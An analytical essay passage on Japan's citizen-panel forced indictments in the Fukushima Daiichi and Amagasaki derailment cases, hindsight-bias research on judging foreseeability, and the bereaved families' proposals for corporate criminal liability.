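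The panel's approach resembles Funayama's argument that the nature of a business can justify guarding against a disaster that has never happened, and the two may be connected. The lawyers had based part of their case on an article by Motoharu Furukawa, a former prosecutor and Funayama's co-author, and claimed that the article gave the panel its theory.

They also pointed out that a court with lay judges can pass a death sentence by a simple majority, while this panel needed eight of 11 votes. The comparison proves little, because the panel was deciding only whether there should be a trial.

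The prosecutors explained their second refusal to the complainants at meetings in Tokyo and Fukushima. They said that protective works may or may not have prevented the accident, and that it was not generally accepted at the time that a tsunami could rise above the 10-metre ground. The courts later acquitted the three for much the same reasons.

### The record so far

Hirayama lists nine forced indictments up to June 2020, with 13 defendants. The TEPCO case was still under appeal when she wrote, so the table adds its outcome.

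| Case | Accused | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Akashi pedestrian bridge crush | Deputy head of a police station | Ended without a verdict on guilt, time limit expired |
| JR West derailment | Three former presidents | Acquittals |
| Okinawa unlisted-share fraud | One person | Acquittal |
| Political funds | The politician Ichiro Ozawa | Acquittal |
| Collision near the Senkaku islands | Chinese fishing captain | Dismissed, he had returned to China |
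| Assault in Tokushima prefecture | Town mayor | Conviction, penalty of 9,000 yen |
| Sexual assault in Kagoshima prefecture | Golf course operator | Acquittal |
| Injury to a child in a judo class | Instructor | Conviction, one year, suspended |
| Fukushima Daiichi | Three TEPCO executives | Two acquittals, one dismissed on death |

Eleven people died in a crush in Akashi in July 2001, and the officer was accused of failing to prevent it (*Improving inquest panel system*, The Japan Times, 2010). His forced indictment in 2010 was the first under the new law. The courts held that the indictment came too late, and the Supreme Court confirmed this in 2016, so no court in that case decided whether he had been negligent.

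A tenth case followed in July 2020, when a panel in Kokura voted to indict a person for defamation over false online claims about a road-rage incident. The Supreme Court's statistics show that panels voted to indict one more suspect in 2023 and none in 2024 or 2025.

### Reading a low conviction rate

Courts convicted two of the first 13 defendants indicted through citizen panels, or about 15%. Japanese courts convict more than 99% of defendants overall, and about 97% of those who deny the charge. The rates are not directly comparable, because prosecutors charge people only when they see a high prospect of conviction, and panels choose from the cases prosecutors declined. Hirayama adds that almost any result can be made to vindicate the prosecutors, because their refusals to charge look right if panels seldom vote for indictment, and also if panels do vote for it and the courts acquit.

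Still, this selection does not fully explain a figure as low as 15%. Japan has an older procedure in which judges, not citizens, can order the trial of an official accused of abusing his powers after prosecutors have declined the case, and an appointed attorney prosecutes there too. Courts convicted nine of the 19 defendants tried this way from 1949 to 2011, according to the Ministry of Justice's *White paper on crime 2012* (2012). Prosecutors evidently decline some winnable cases, though deciding whether an officer hit a prisoner is very different from deciding whether an executive could foresee a tsunami.

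Forced indictments are also too few to give a reliable conviction rate. Seven of the nine cases produced a verdict on guilt, and two of those were convictions. Even if each of the seven had a 50% chance of conviction, the probability of two or fewer convictions would be about 23%.

Four of the cases were about negligence, and the only defendant convicted in them was the judo instructor, who taught the class himself. The other seven were senior people accused of failing to prevent a disaster. That pattern fits what the courts said about foreseeability, and if a panel forces another indictment of a senior person on those grounds, the result will probably be the same.

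Panels also rarely send people to trial. In 2025 they dealt with 2,220 suspects and found indictment appropriate for two. Since 2009, 66 suspects have reached the second stage, and panels voted to indict 16 of them.

### What a public trial is worth

The complainants' lawyers wanted the Fukushima case tried so that an open court would examine what caused the accident and who was responsible. They got much of what they wanted, since the Tokyo District Court held more than 30 hearings and the judgments set out what each executive had heard about the tsunami risk, and when. *Japan's Prosecutorial Review Commissions* (2011) records that the Daily Yomiuri supported the first forced indictment, in the Akashi case, for much the same reason.

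Some of the evidence had come out before the trial. The lawyers' 2015 petitions drew on interview records from the government's accident inquiry and on a book by the journalist Takashi Soeda, who had used information requests. The trial then gave both sides a chance to test the evidence. For instance, the claim that a management meeting had adopted the Long-Term Evaluation in February 2008 looked damaging until the judges compared it with the meeting's papers.

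The system's supporters also value it as a check on prosecutors. Fukurai (2012), in *Japan's lay judges, and why Australia should listen up*, thought its greatest effect was that panels could prosecute members of groups who had formerly been untouchable. A panel's objection can also lead prosecutors to bring a charge themselves. Hirayama's figures show that prosecutors changed their minds about 27% of the suspects concerned from 2001 to 2008, and about 16% from 2010 to 2018, even though panels had gained the power to override them in 2009. The mix of cases may have changed, so the fall doesn't prove that the reform backfired, but it does suggest that the threat of a forced indictment has had little influence on prosecutors.

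However, these prosecutions were a long burden on the defendants. The JR West presidents waited more than seven years between the second vote and their final acquittal. Takekuro and Muto waited nearly ten, and Katsumata died before his case ended. Appeals account for much of the delay. Public prosecutors did not appeal Yamazaki's acquittal, while the appointed attorneys appealed both of their cases to the Supreme Court.

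The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune warned in 2012 that panels seemed inclined to give way to public opinion in political cases and in accidents with many victims. Some scholars still welcome a lower bar for charging. Hirayama quotes Akira Goto's hope that it would move the real decision into the courtroom and end the assumption that anyone charged must be guilty. Hiroshi Nakajima agrees that the trial should matter more but objects to lowering the bar, because being a defendant is itself a heavy burden. Nakajima has the stronger case for now. As long as more than 99% of defendants are convicted, the public will keep treating an indictment as near-proof of guilt, and an acquittal ten years later does little to make up for that.

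### Whether another charge would have done better

The procedure narrowed the Fukushima case before it reached a judge. The complainants left the officials out of their first application, and only three of the six remaining suspects received the required eight votes. The charge was broad. As the Supreme Court of Japan summarised the amended version, it alleged that the three had a duty to take protective and other appropriate measures if a natural event might endanger the reactors. This was later reduced to a duty to shut down the reactors only because of gaps in the attorneys' proof about the protective works.

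So the charge did limit the outcome, mainly because it left out TEPCO's failure to report the calculation, a failure Justice Kusano later singled out. The complainants' lawyers had noticed that failure by April 2015. They quoted what Masaru Kobayashi, who headed NISA's seismic safety office, had told the accident inquiry. He said that when TEPCO finally produced the figure on 7 March 2011, he told the company that its timetable was too slow and that it must start the works sooner.

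This is some evidence that an earlier report would have had an effect. But the same lawyers also cited his account of being warned that he could lose his job if he got too involved with the tsunami of 869. So his evidence does not settle whether the government would have ordered the works promptly, which Kusano left open.

### Proposals for change

In June 2012 the justice minister, Makoto Taki, said that the forced indictment system needed a review. In 2016 the Japan Federation of Bar Associations proposed that panels take legal advice more often at the first vote, and that the state remove the cap on appointed attorneys' pay. Hirayama wanted panels to be slightly more active and more open, for example by having the legal adviser explain a vote to the press. She also notes that it is unclear how far prosecutors have to help the appointed attorneys, who depend on them and the police for any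 further investigation. This is a serious handicap in a case as technical as Fukushima.

The TEPCO decision of March 2025 brought demands to restrict forced indictment. In an April editorial, *Mandatory Indictment System* (2025), the Yomiuri's English-language paper, whose predecessor had welcomed the Akashi indictment, said that defendants often face long periods of uncertainty and that many cases end in acquittal. It suggested that the state examine past cases and consider narrowing the range of cases open to forced indictment.

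If that meant excluding large accidents, it would spare executives some long and probably hopeless trials. It would also close the only route by which the bereaved have brought the heads of JR West and TEPCO before a criminal court, and Japan does not allow the companies themselves to be charged. Restricting the appointed attorneys' right to appeal acquittals would address the delay more directly. The JR West presidents' case would then have ended in 2013 and the TEPCO case in 2019, each after a full public trial.

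## Hindsight and the judgment of past risks

The citizens who voted to put six executives on trial and the judges who acquitted them all knew that a train had overturned at Amagasaki and that the sea had flooded Fukushima Daiichi. A court has to decide what someone could have foreseen, and it always does so after the event. Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how much knowing an outcome changes people's view of what came before it.

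Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. Outcome bias is the tendency to think worse of a decision because it ended badly. Suppose a manager skips an inspection when the chance of a failure is 1 in 1,000, and the part then fails. A colleague who insists that the chance was obviously 1 in 20 shows hindsight bias. A colleague who accepts 1 in 1,000 but calls the manager careless only because the part failed shows outcome bias. According to *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, an article on accident claims, both biases lead people to judge a defendant more harshly. Hindsight bias matters most when judges decide whether the accident was foreseeable, but outcome bias can affect the rest of the verdict even when they estimate the risk correctly.

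### Learning from an accident

It is often reasonable to change one's mind after an accident. Fischhoff and Beyth, who did some of the early research, give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Someone draws two red and two blue, putting each back, and then draws another blue. The estimated chance of drawing blue was 50% before the fifth draw and should be a little higher after it.

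The same reasoning applies to a dangerous plant. Suppose the yearly risk of a serious accident is either 1% or 10%, and the evidence favours neither figure. The best estimate is then halfway between them, at 5.5%. If an accident happens that year, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the higher figure was right:

(0.5 × 0.10) ÷ (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.05 ÷ 0.055 ≈ 91%

The accident raises the best estimate of the yearly risk from 5.5% to about 9.2%, and anyone planning a second plant of the same design should use the new figure. But the manager who ran the first plant had only the 5.5% estimate. The accident is evidence about the risk, but not about what he could have known, because it had not happened when he made his decision.

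A long safe record changes the result a great deal. If the plant had run for 40 years without an accident, the probability that the higher figure was correct would have fallen to about 2%, and an accident the next year would raise it only to about 18%. Even after the accident, the plant would more likely have been a fairly safe one that was unlucky.

In *Hindsight Evidence*, Wittlin (2016) argues that lawyers have been too suspicious of outcomes as evidence, since a bad result can indicate a bad decision. This is persuasive when nobody knows what the defendant did. If a car leaves the road and there are no witnesses, the crash makes it more likely that the driver was speeding. The argument is less persuasive when documents already show what the defendant knew and did, as they largely did for the TEPCO executives. The dispute there was over whether the information was good enough to act on,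 and the tsunami could not change how well supported a 2002 report was when it was written.

### What the experiments found

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the original account of the first experiments on hindsight, which date from 1975. Students in Israel read short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Some students learned nothing about the result, while the others read that one of the four outcomes had happened, whether or not it had.

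In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability when they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Among English-speaking students, for instance, the estimate for a British victory rose from 34% to 57% when they read that the British had won, and the estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from 21% to 38% when they read that the Gurkhas had won.

Fischhoff then asked 80 students to answer as if they did not know the outcome. The gap narrowed only to 9.2 points, a change that could be due to chance. Another 94 students guessed how people who had not been told the outcome had answered, which is closer to what a court does when it reconstructs an executive's view. Students who had read an outcome still gave it a probability 8.7 points higher than those who had not.

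The effect was larger, relative to the starting odds, for outcomes that had seemed less likely, which is worrying for trials about rare disasters. However, the least likely outcome in these experiments started at about 6%, so the results may not carry over to a danger of 1 in 10,000.

Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, involved 890 people and found a moderate average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One failure, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda et al., 2025), tested 431 Brazilians with the same experiment and found no significant difference, though a pooled analysis gave a small effect of 0.12. The other failure, from 2024, also looked at depressive symptoms and reported its result in almost the same words, so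 the two may not be independent. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), an older analysis of 122 studies, found that the effect was real but small overall. It seems unwise to assume that hindsight overwhelms everyone who looks back at an accident.

The effect was much larger in an experiment about negligence. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording with slides about a city with a new drawbridge. An operator to watch the bridge in winter would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so hiring one was worthwhile if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. One group heard the evidence as if at a planning meeting and decided whether to hire the operator. The others heard almost identical evidence as if at a trial, after the city had refused to pay and a barge and ice had dammed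 the river under the bridge.

Six of the 25 students at the planning meeting (24%) would have hired the operator, while 29 of the 51 at the trial (57%) held the city liable for not hiring him.

The students who refused to hire him seem to have been right. A witness said that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years. Even if all five years had brought a flood, the yearly chance would have been about 8%, below the 10% needed, unless ice could also block the bridge at lower water. Kamin and Rachlinski did not tell the students at the trial about the burden of proof, and they concede that this may have exaggerated the difference. A criminal court judge who somewhat overestimates the risk may still have a reasonable doubt.

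### Judges and a river in flood

Professional judges, not juries, decided the JR West and TEPCO cases, and the few earlier studies of judges had produced conflicting results. Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan therefore gave 84 German judges one of two versions of a criminal negligence case, only one of which included the outcome. *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, Palo Alto University's summary of their 2016 article, reports that judges who knew the outcome thought the harm more foreseeable and therefore found negligence more often. The judges in the study had an average age of 31 and at most eight years' trial experience, so the result may not hold for more senior judges.

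Knowing the outcome affected judges' answers when the researchers asked whether the particular harm that occurred had been foreseeable, but made no significant difference when they asked about harm in general. This is a problem for the Japanese standard of concrete foreseeability. The standard protects defendants from conviction on a vague fear, but it requires judges to assess the specific accident, which is what they find hardest to forget. Oeberst and Goeckenjan were cautious about the comparison, because judges who knew the outcome may have had it in mind even when asked about harm in general.

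Psychologists in Japan have tested the effect for an actual trial. Three kindergarten teachers had taken children to a riverside, where a flash flood killed a child, and the court had to decide whether the teachers could have predicted the flood. Yama, Akita and Kawasaki (2017), in *Hindsight bias on muddiness judgment of water*, showed university students four photographs of the river taken before the flood. Students who knew about the flood thought the water looked muddier and a flood was more likely than students who did not know. Two of the three researchers worked at a law office and the study was intended for use as testimony, so the result needs independent replication. If it holds up, even a reliably dated photograph can mislead, because people who know about the disaster see more signs of danger in it.

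### What reduces the effect

Kamin and Rachlinski reviewed earlier studies in which telling people to try harder, paying them for unbiased answers or warning them about hindsight did little to reduce hindsight bias. In their own experiment, a judge reminded half of the trial group that hindsight is always perfect and asked them to imagine how events could have gone differently. In that half, 56% held the city liable, compared with 58% of the others. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, is more hopeful about jury instructions and calls one promising. The wording may matter, since the methods that had worked before made people state reasons why something else might have happened.

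In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń compared several remedies in ten experiments with 2,043 people in all. In their main story, a farmer whose workers sleep near a river spends her flood-protection money on new kitchens. In one ending nothing happens, and in the other a flood kills a worker and his two children. The table gives the difference between the two endings in standard deviations.

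| Remedy | Effect on judgments of negligence | Effect on deserved punishment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 1.18 |
| Estimate the risk before learning the ending | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| Read both endings, then learn which was true | Not significant | 0.44 |
| Learn that an expert put the risk at 5% | 0.28, not significant | 0.63 |

When people compared the two farmers side by side, about four in five rated them equally negligent. Evidently, most people agree that luck should not decide whether someone was negligent once they notice the issue. But even in a direct comparison, many thought the farmer whose workers died deserved more punishment, so this part of the effect may be a considered view rather than an error.

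The expert's figure helped, but more than half the participants still put the risk above 5% after reading it. The larger difficulty is that real experts often disagree, as they did about earthquakes off Fukushima, so the appointed attorneys and the defence could each have called a specialist with a different number.

Oeberst and Goeckenjan point out that harm is part of the offence in Germany, so courts there could not keep the outcome from the people who judge negligence, even though some lawyers would prefer that. Harm is also part of the offence under Japan's Article 211. They suggest giving an expert witness only the information the defendant had, but accept that this is impossible once a case is famous. A version of this might have worked for the Amagasaki crash. The court could have given foreign engineers the data on all of JR West's curves as they stood in 1996, without names, and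 asked which ones they would fit with ATS first. The engineers would have had no reason to look for one curve in particular.

### What looked decisive only afterwards

Fischhoff also asked his students how much each fact in a description had mattered, and their answers varied with the outcome they believed. Students who believed that the British had won gave great weight to the fact that the officers had learned caution after early defeats, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it much less.

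After the Amagasaki crash in 2005, for example, the freight derailment in Hokkaido looked like a warning, but the railways that dealt with it in 1996 drew lessons about slopes. The sharp drop in the speed limit at Amagasaki also stands out now because everyone knows where to look, though a list of speed limits would have revealed it before the crash.

Old timetables were the best protection against error in the JR West case. Without them, it would be natural to assume that trains had always approached the curve as fast as they did in 2005.

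In hindsight, the great tsunamis of earlier centuries seem to lead up to the 2011 disaster at Fukushima. The 15.7-metre figure also looks like a correct forecast, although the contractor had modelled a different earthquake.

Documents settled some disputes in the defendants' favour, such as the one over the management meeting of February 2008, and others against them. Because of the record of June 2008, Muto could not claim that he had never heard that a tsunami could rise above the site. *Postdiction*, a review of how later events alter perception and memory, suggests that hindsight bias may explain why accusers and accused see a nuclear accident so differently. Hindsight bias cannot fully explain the disagreement here, because the seismologists had disagreed before the accident.

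### The danger of trusting the industry's view

The experiments measure the gap between judgments made before and after an event, but they do not establish that the earlier judgment was right. Kamin and Rachlinski raise the possibility of a "foresight bias", in which people underestimate whatever has not happened yet. A court that worries only about hindsight can make this mistake in the defendant's favor, by finding that nobody in the industry was alarmed at the time and concluding that there was no cause for alarm.

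Both sets of acquittals are open to this objection, because the courts relied partly on what other railways, nuclear operators and regulators had not done. Justice Miura, dissenting in the evacuees' case, made a similar complaint.

Common practice does have some value as evidence. If several companies examine a danger separately and decide that it is remote, a manager who agrees with them is probably not reckless. But if a hundred railways never did the calculation, their practice is no more informative than that of one, because none of them assessed the danger. On this point the TEPCO defendants had the stronger case, since some of the bodies that set the Evaluation aside had at least considered it.

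A judge can exclude hindsight without adopting the industry's standards. The court should consider only the information available in 1996 or 2008, but other companies' habits are only partial evidence of what a careful person would have concluded from it. Kunieda's formula for overturning had been in print since 1972, so using it to assess what a railway could have known in 1996 is not hindsight. It would still be unfair to treat every executive as if he had read it. Common practice is a better excuse for a president who had no particular reason to doubt his engineers than for the company whose engineers never looked into the risk.

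An accusation of hindsight can also be too convenient, as when the Tokyo High Court used it to answer criticism of the regulator's conduct before the disaster.

### Records from before the event

In early 1972 Fischhoff and Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of events during President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to remember their estimates. They remembered giving higher estimates than they really had for events they believed had happened, and lower estimates for events they believed had not.

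The written estimates also showed that events people had called very unlikely or impossible happened more often than those estimates implied. By the time people looked back, they had largely forgotten this, and hardly any of the events they remembered as unlikely seemed to have happened. Hindsight bias can therefore keep managers complacent, because those who misremember a disaster as something they half expected will not learn how wrong their estimates were. The public, meanwhile, will think that the managers ignored an obvious danger.

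A dated record helps keep a prosecutor from attributing later knowledge to the defendant, and a defendant from claiming that nobody could have known what his own staff had told him. It also lets a court judge a company's conduct against the company's own information rather than its rivals' conduct. TEPCO's 2008 tsunami calculation served as such a record, whether or not it was reliable. Nobody had written down an overturning speed for the curve at Amagasaki, so the judges had to work out what an engineer would have found if asked.

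Such records, pooled across many sites, can show that an entire industry is too confident. If the owners of 100 plants each put the chance of a serious accident at 1 in 10,000 a year, they should expect a total of 0.3 accidents over 30 years, with about a 4% chance of two or more. Two accidents would therefore be strong evidence that the estimates were too low, and an owner could no longer safely rely on everyone else using the same figure.

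The records have to be fairly complete to be useful. After a disaster, investigators search the files for the warning that came true, and they may never see the many that didn't. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear". A judge who wants to know how alarming a memo was in 2008 should see the other memos the same person received that year, including those about dangers that never occurred.

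People who expect a court to read their estimates may also write them differently. An engineer who believes the chance of disaster is 5% may write "remote" instead, because a prosecutor could later use the number as evidence. The most useful records are therefore ones that somebody needed for another purpose, such as choosing the height of a wall, and that give the reasons and objections as well as the number.

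## The bereaved families' campaign to punish companies

In each trial over the derailment, the judges asked what one executive had known or could have known. Many of the families bereaved at Amagasaki thought this was the wrong question. One department of a large railway may know how fast trains approach a curve, another how tight the curve is, and a third where safety equipment will be installed next. The company then has all the information needed to recognise the danger, though perhaps nobody in it does. After the Supreme Court upheld the presidents' acquittals in 2017, Japan Today quoted Hiroshi Yasuhara, a retired judge who advises bereaved families, as saying the ruling confirmed that criminal liability for a major accident is harder to establish for more senior people in a company.

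The families had evidence of this from an inquiry they conducted jointly with JR West. Yasakazu Asano, a bereaved relative and urban planning consultant, had persuaded the company to take part. He died in October 2026, aged 84, and the Kobe Shimbun's *浅野弥三一さん、巨大企業を動かした信念* (2026) recalls his view that the bereaved have a duty to find out why an accident happened. The inquiry's report on the organisational and structural causes came out on the sixth anniversary of the crash. According to a later book on the derailment, the joint work showed that JR West had planned its ATS programme independently of its higher speeds, new trains and faster timetables. Engineers and managers had worked separately, and nobody noticed the combined effect of their decisions. JR West has since accepted much of this. In its own paper on the lessons of the crash, it blames the lack of any organisation-wide system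 for ensuring safety.

### The association and its bill

Some of the families began with a study group and then, with lawyers, founded an association whose name roughly means "the group to bring about organisational punishment". Organisational punishment is their term for making the company itself criminally liable for a fatal accident. Shigemi Omori, whose daughter died in the crash, leads the association. His deputy, Kunio Matsumoto, lost a relative when ceiling panels fell onto the road in the Sasago tunnel in 2012 and killed nine people. Yasuhara is one of its four advisers.

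At the twentieth anniversary service in April 2025, relatives still thought JR West should have had to answer for the missing automatic train stop (ATS) system, Japan Today reported. A year later, the families were still asking for organisations to be punished, according to Japan Today's *Memorial service held for 107 victims of 2005 fatal train derailment*. Companies still could not be held criminally liable for such an accident.

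The association published its case as a book in 2021. The philosopher Nishimoto reproduces the bill in *企業の刑事責任とCorporate Moral Agency* (西本, 2022). It has two short articles:

1. If a company's representative, agent or employee commits the Article 211 offence in an accident arising from its business, and someone dies, the company faces a fine of up to 5 million yen.
2. The court may raise the maximum to the company's net assets in the previous business year, except for the state and local governments.

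The bill covers only deaths, so a company would not be fined for an accident that only injured people. It also does not specify whether the "previous" year is the one before the accident or the one before the judgment. The difference could matter a great deal after a disaster on the scale of Fukushima, which can wipe out a company's net assets within months.

The bill would add a dual liability provision, of the kind Japan already has in hundreds of statutes, to a Penal Code offence. In a 1957 case about a tax on admission tickets, the Supreme Court held that when an employee breaks the law under such a provision, the employer is presumed to have been negligent in choosing or supervising him, and escapes punishment only by proving that it took the necessary care. A Cabinet Office collection of rulings, *法人処罰（両罰規定）に関する判例*, pairs this decision with one from 1965, in which the presumption survived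 an employer's objection that nobody can really prove the absence of fault. The same presumption would apply under the bill, so prosecutors would have to prove the individual's offence and the company would have to prove its own care.

### Trying the two companies under the bill

For the derailment, prosecutors would start with the driver. Although he was dead and could not be tried, they could prove that he had negligently entered the curve far too fast. JR West would then have to show that its precautions against such an error had been adequate. The association believes the company would have failed to do so. Several criminal-law scholars, including Matsumiya, have argued that it would have escaped punishment because the courts had already found that its executives were not negligent.

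The scholars are right if the only precaution considered is ATS at that one curve, since the courts found that no executive had reason to single it out. But a railway that had to prove it took care over its drivers would also have to defend its tight timetable and its retraining of drivers. The executives' trials did not decide whether those were adequate. Any doubt would also count against the company, whereas it had helped the executives. A conviction seems more likely than not, but some of the bereaved might find it hard to accept, because the court would first have to find that the 23-year-old driver, who died in the crash, had committed a crime.

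The bill would do much less about Fukushima. Nobody at the plant made a mistake comparable to the driver's, and the tsunami would have flooded the site however well the operators did their jobs. Prosecutors would need to show that someone else at TEPCO had committed the offence. The obvious candidates are the three executives, whom no court convicted, and the engineers, whom prosecutors declined to charge. Without an individual offender, there would be no offence to attribute to the company, and the reversed burden of proof would not apply.

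This result is awkward for a campaign that began with the problem of divided knowledge. The bill works well when a low-level worker makes an obvious error that the company failed to guard against, but badly when the company's failure consists of many small omissions, none of them criminal. Nishimoto makes the same criticism. The association seems aware of the problem, since it calls the bill a first step and wants Japan to study a law like Britain's for the longer term.

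### Starting from the company

Under Fujiki's older theory, which treats the enterprise as the responsible actor, a court first judges the company's activity as a whole and then divides responsibility among individuals by rank. Maeda explains that under the first step the company itself would be criminally liable, and under the second, presidents and other senior people would be punished more heavily.

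The first half of the theory fits the Amagasaki crash well. A court could compare the ATS plan with the timetables and ask whether a competent railway would have let them become inconsistent, without asking who had noticed. The second half is much harder to defend. Even if the company is guilty because nobody connected the facts, the president isn't necessarily more to blame than anyone else. His rank gave him the power to set up a department to connect them, which is a reason to examine how he used that power but not to assume he misused it, and the Kobe judges who acquitted Yamazaki refused to make that assumption.

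Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 in effect keeps the first half and drops the second. An organisation commits the offence if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and is a gross breach of a duty of care it owed to the person who died. A breach is gross if the conduct falls far below what can reasonably be expected of the organisation in the circumstances. The way senior management managed or organised the activities must be a substantial element in the breach. "Senior management" means people who play significant roles in running the whole organisation or a substantial part of it, or in deciding how it is run.

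The jury must consider whether the organisation broke health and safety law, and how seriously. It may also consider attitudes and accepted practices within the organisation that encouraged the failure or led people to tolerate it. The fine has no upper limit. An individual cannot be convicted of this offence, even as an accomplice, but can still face a separate manslaughter charge.

Almond and Arthur, in *업무상 사망에 대한 사용자의 형사책임*, write that the Act was meant to deter companies from breaking safety law and to build public trust that the state can control powerful firms. The legal scholar Shim, in *사업장 중대안전사고의 규율*, puts more weight on changing legal culture. People had not regarded breaches of workplace safety law as real crimes, and the Act was meant to change that for fatal breaches.

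Most of the companies convicted under the Act in its first decade were small or medium-sized. The first, Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, had about eight employees, and in 2011 the court fined it £385,000 over the death of a geologist in a collapsed trench. One likely reason is the senior management test, which is easy to meet when the director gives the orders on site and difficult when decisions pass through several layers of management. Yasuhara's complaint about senior officials could therefore still apply in another form, because the largest companies would remain the hardest to convict.

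### Trying them under the British test

JR West owed its passengers a duty of care, and its senior managers approved both the timetables and the ATS programme, so the dispute would be about whether the breach was gross. The defence would repeat that no law required ATS on curves and that most railways had not fitted it. The prosecution would answer that the company kept raising the pressure on drivers at a place where one mistake could kill many passengers, and that nobody was responsible for checking that pressure against the danger. The Kobe District Court thought JR West fell short of what people could expect of a leading railway. To convict, a British jury would have to find that the company fell far short, and it could reasonably decide either way.

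The British Act would remove an obstacle that TEPCO's prosecutors did not really face, because the company's knowledge was not divided in the same way. Muto was senior management by any definition, he had the 15.7-metre figure, and he decided what to do about it. Prosecutors would still have to prove that referring a disputed warning to experts fell far below what one can expect of a nuclear operator, and that a better-run company would have prevented the deaths.

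If prosecutors could charge TEPCO itself, they could present its conduct as a whole without attributing each failing to an individual. They could combine the study without a deadline, the lack of cheap interim measures and the long delay in reporting the tsunami estimate to the regulator. That would make a stronger case about TEPCO's attitude to safety than any of the charges the courts heard. But it would do little to show that the buildings would have stayed dry if TEPCO had acted differently, and a conviction still seems unlikely.

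| | Families' bill | British Act |
|---|---|---|
| What prosecutors must prove first | An individual's offence | A gross breach by the organisation |
| Who must prove the company's care or lack of it | The company | The prosecution |
| Maximum fine | 5 million yen, or net assets | No limit |
| JR West | Conviction more likely than not | Could go either way |
| TEPCO | Almost certainly no conviction | Conviction unlikely |

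### Can a company be to blame?

The oldest objection is that a company has no mind, so it cannot be guilty. The constitutional lawyer Tatsukichi Minobe argued in 1939 that true crimes are moral wrongs, which only a being that can tell right from wrong can commit. He accepted that companies could break administrative rules, because a company that owes tax can fail to pay it. Italy's constitution similarly makes criminal responsibility personal, so a 2001 decree imposes what it calls "administrative" liability on companies for their people's crimes. Criminal courts decide these cases (Yoshinaka 2011, *イタリア刑法における企業犯罪の法的規制*).

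The scholar Tomomi Kawasaki uses Minobe's concession to argue against him. Negligence is also a breach of duty, so a company that can breach a duty to pay tax can also breach a duty to take care. Kawasaki defines the company's duty as setting up and running a proper system for preventing offences, and the company escapes punishment if it proves that it did so. Japan has already accepted fines on companies for fatal negligence in one field. Under the Fire Service Act, as reproduced in the Ministry of Justice's *過失により人を死傷させた罪について*, a company could be fined up to 3 million yen if its staff carelessly let dangerous materials escape, created a risk of fire and so killed someone. It is hard to see why a company can be to blame for such a death but not for one caused by a train derailment.

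Philosophers have also argued that a company can hold a position that none of its members holds. Suppose three directors vote separately on whether a danger is serious and whether the remedy is affordable. The first says yes to both, the second thinks the danger is serious but the remedy too expensive, and the third thinks the remedy is affordable but the danger slight. Both motions pass by two votes to one. The company is committed to the view that it faces a serious danger it can afford to remove, although only one director believes this.

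The example shows how a company can decide something that most of its directors reject. JR West failed differently, because nobody there raised the question. Nishimoto would extend the argument to cases where every individual is ignorant but the organisation's behaviour as a whole still breaches its duty. This is plausible for negligence, which has never required a guilty thought, but it needs a standard for what the organisation should have done. Without one, a court could treat the accident itself as proof of the breach.

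A Swiss provision in force since October 2003, which Matsubara translates in *スイス新刑法典における企業処罰規定*, treats an offence committed in a company's business as the company's own if the company's defective organisation makes it impossible to attribute the act to a particular person. The maximum fine was 5 million francs. The provision covers a firm whose records are too disorganised to show who did what. It still requires that somebody committed an offence, so it would probably not reach a company in which no single person had done enough to be guilty.

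### Who pays the fine

Shareholders bear the cost of a company's fine, and customers or taxpayers may bear some of it too. The usual reply is that shareholders also benefit when a company saves money on safety, and that they can replace the directors. How well fines work depends on their size. If the yearly chance of a fatal disaster is 1 in 1,000 and conviction is certain, a fine of 5 million yen costs the company an average of 5,000 yen a year, far less than ATS at a single curve. If the court could take the company's net assets of, say, 500 billion yen, the average would be 500 million yen a year, enough to equip more than 400 curves at the prices the Kobe court used.

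But this kind of deterrence is weakest for the largest disasters. When compensation alone would ruin a company, as at Fukushima, its shareholders have nothing more to lose from a fine, and the money would go to the state while victims were still waiting for compensation. The families have a better argument for punishing companies in these cases, which is that a public court should decide whether the organisation was at fault.

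### Whether witnesses would still talk

Accident investigators need people to admit mistakes, but people who fear prosecution have good reason not to. The Amagasaki crash investigation went wrong in a related way. While the investigators were drafting their report, one of them leaked information to Yamazaki, by then JR West's president. Yamazaki asked him to have parts of the draft reconsidered, and the investigator argued for changes at the commission's meetings. The affair came to light in September 2009, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *JR西日本福知山線事故調査に関わる不祥事問題の検証と事故調査システムの改革に関する提言（案）* (2011). The full review also had to examine documents that the investigators had never received.

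In a December 2009 submission to that review, Omori accused the investigators of obscuring the missing ATS, and of discussing only two of five earlier derailments to make the danger look unforeseeable. He thought they were trying to shield JR West and the transport ministry. This is a bereaved father's inference about motive, and the other derailments were less similar to the crash than he implied. But his suspicion shows that the leak had left relatives unable to take the official account on trust.

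All this happened when only individuals could be prosecuted. A law that put the company's net assets at stake would give management a stronger motive to influence investigators and to have lawyers prepare every employee interviewed. The association replies that a company obliged to prove its own care would have to bring its records into court. This is true of records that help the company, but it is less clear that the company would have to produce the others.

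The joint inquiry is better evidence for the families. JR West took part in it and published the results in April 2011, while Yamazaki was awaiting judgment and the three former presidents were under indictment. So the threat of prosecution did not stop the company from discussing its failings, though nobody knows what individual employees withheld.

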